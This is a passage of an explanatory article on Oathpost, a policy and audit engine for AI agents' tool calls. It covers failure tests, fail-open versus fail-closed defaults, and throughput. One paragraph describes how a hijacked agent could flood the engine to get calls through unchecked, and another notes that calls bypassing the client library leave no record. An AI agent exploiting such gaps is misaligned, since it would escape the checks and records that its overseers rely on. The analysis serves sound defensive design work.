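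The zero is still weaker evidence than 125,112 decisions might suggest, because most of the danger comes in the fraction of a second around a failure, and Shaw caused most kinds of failure only five times each. The tests stopped the database program but never cut power to the machine. They also included no call that an enforced rule denied, so they do not show how Oathpost records such denials during a failure. Shaw built both Oathpost and the checking program, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

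### Why "recorded" does not mean "ran"

In 287 cases, the engine saved a decision but the client never received an answer. Suppose the engine approves a $450 refund and saves the decision, and then the connection fails. If the agent's software blocks any call for which it receives no answer, the shop never pays the refund, yet the chain contains an "allow" for it.

A late answer has a similar effect, because Oathpost's client library treats the engine as unavailable after two seconds. The test program waited up to ten seconds, and 4,548 of the decisions it received (3.6%) arrived after the two-second limit. Nearly half came from the two Redis faults, where the engine waited one second for each failed attempt to read a counter. Most of the rest came from requests that had queued during an outage and received a decision once the service recovered.

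No change to the policy engine can remove this uncertainty completely, because the connection can always fail after the database has saved the record and before the client learns the decision. Shaw suggests reducing it by having the client send its deadline with the request, so that the engine can decline to record a decision that is already too late.

Even an answer that arrives on time does not show that the action succeeded, because the refund tool might fail afterwards. To find out whether the shop paid, an auditor has to match the operation ID with the application's own log or check the payment records.

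Retries could add a further error by recording the same call twice. Shaw found from reading the code that this could happen if the database saves a record but the engine returns an error, and the client then tries again. An auditor who counted records could then count one refund twice. In one of the 70 runs, the database saved a record and the engine returned an error, but the test program never retried.

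### What happens when there is no answer

An operator chooses what the client library does when it gets no decision. With the setting `closed`, it refuses the call. With `open_with_alert`, it writes a gap marker, a note on the local disk that the call ran without a decision, and then lets the call run.

Oathpost's default is `open_with_alert`, even for agents whose rules are supposed to be enforced. If the engine is down and nobody has changed the default, the refund tool will pay a 900-dollar refund despite a 500-dollar cap. The gap marker lets the auditor learn of the payment afterwards but does not stop it. Oathpost's documentation recommends `closed` for every enforced role, and Shaw's guarantee for enforced roles applies only with that setting.

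The default may also give an attacker a way around the rules. Each worker process of the policy engine accepts at most 64 requests at once and returns an error for any more. The client library treats this error like an outage and, after up to two retries, applies the operator's setting. A hijacked agent that sent enough calls at the same time might therefore get some of them through unchecked. Shaw did not test this.

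Unless a role is both enforced and set to `closed`, the engine keeps making decisions without the counters when Redis is lost, so a limit on refunds per hour would stop working. The record at least shows this by marking the affected rules as "not evaluated" instead of passed.

Shaw tested both settings with the real client library in 20 further runs with 17,810 calls, killing the database, the policy engine or Redis in 15 of them:

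| Role | Calls | Ran with a recorded decision only | Ran with a gap marker only | Ran with both | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced, `closed` | 9,163 | 8,799 | 0 | 0 | 364 |
| Observing, `open_with_alert` | 8,647 | 8,479 | 103 | 65 | 0 |

No enforced call ran without a recorded "allow", and every observing call that ran left a recorded decision, a gap marker or both. The 65 calls that left both occurred when Redis failed. The client library timed out after two seconds, wrote a gap marker and ran the call, and the engine later recorded a decision. An auditor who added the decisions and gap markers together would count these calls twice.

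The 364 refusals resulted from failing closed. In the disk-full test, the engine returned errors for 1,836 requests because it had no space to store audit records. A shop can probably tolerate delayed refunds, but a hospital might prefer to let an agent look up a patient's allergies during an outage, even if the lookup leaves only a gap marker.

Shaw assumes that every call goes through the client library, which, like FORGE's wrappers, runs inside the agent's own software. A call that bypasses it leaves neither a decision nor a gap marker. According to a draft standard that Shaw cites, "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record.

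### The price of waiting for the disk

On Shaw's laptop, Oathpost could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The figure varied from 19.4 to 63.9 across five repetitions, so it is only a rough guide to other machines. If each agent made one tool call every five seconds, the median rate would support about 290 agents.

The limit arises because each hash depends on the previous one, so the database has to add a customer's records one at a time. Each addition locks the end of the chain for about 13 milliseconds, which allows at most:

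1 / 0.013 s ≈ 77 records a second

Other customers have their own chains and do not have to wait. Four customers together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

Waiting for the disk accounts for only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds. Shaw estimates that messages between the engine and the database take another 4.5, and attributes most of the rest to preparing the record and computing its hash. Asynchronous commit therefore raised the median only from 58.5 to 59.6 decisions a second, which is within the variation between runs. It also lost records in every crash.

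The distance between the engine and the database matters more, because they exchange four messages and replies while the chain is locked. If the database were in another data centre and each exchange took 3 milliseconds longer, the lock would last about 25 milliseconds and the limit would fall by roughly half. Shaw proposes combining the four exchanges into one, or letting several records share a single wait for the disk. With either change, each record would still be saved before the answer goes out, but Shaw has not measured either.

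### Answering before the record is safe

Some systems risk losing records in return for speed. Shaw describes a prototype by N. K. S. Beshane that can hold records in a buffer and answer before they are safely on disk. In this mode it handled 27,193 requests a second, compared with about 242 when it saved each record first. These figures come from tests of separate components on one machine, so they are not comparable with Oathpost's 58.5, which covers the whole decision.

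At the higher speed, a crash that destroyed the last tenth of a second of records would leave about 2,700 answers with no record. Beshane's prototype gives the client a signed receipt that shows whether the record was already on disk. A client that keeps its receipts could later prove that a record is missing, much as Shaw's checking program did. A company could also let an agent look up a product while the record is still buffered, but require the record to be on disk before the agent pays a refund.

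OPA's own decision log is less similar to Oathpost's approach. According to Shaw, OPA holds the log in memory, uploads it periodically, and discards the oldest entries if the buffer fills. This is suitable for monitoring traffic, but an auditor cannot assume that a decision missing from the log was never made.

### Microsoft's link from policy to evidence

In August 2026, Microsoft outlined a broader architecture for governing AI applications and agents. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026), the architecture covers nine areas of governance and has four functions: policy, control, visibility and proof. It is intended to connect an organisation's policies to run-time enforcement and audit evidence, so that the organisation can verify that systems in production meet its requirements.

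In the refund example, the policy would be the 500-dollar cap, and the control would be the check that refuses a 900-dollar refund. Visibility would let staff see refusals and outages as they happen, and the saved decisions would provide proof. An auditor could start from the written cap, find the rule that implements it, and look up the decisions made under each version of that rule. The auditor would also need the gap markers and payment records to find refunds the shop paid during an outage.
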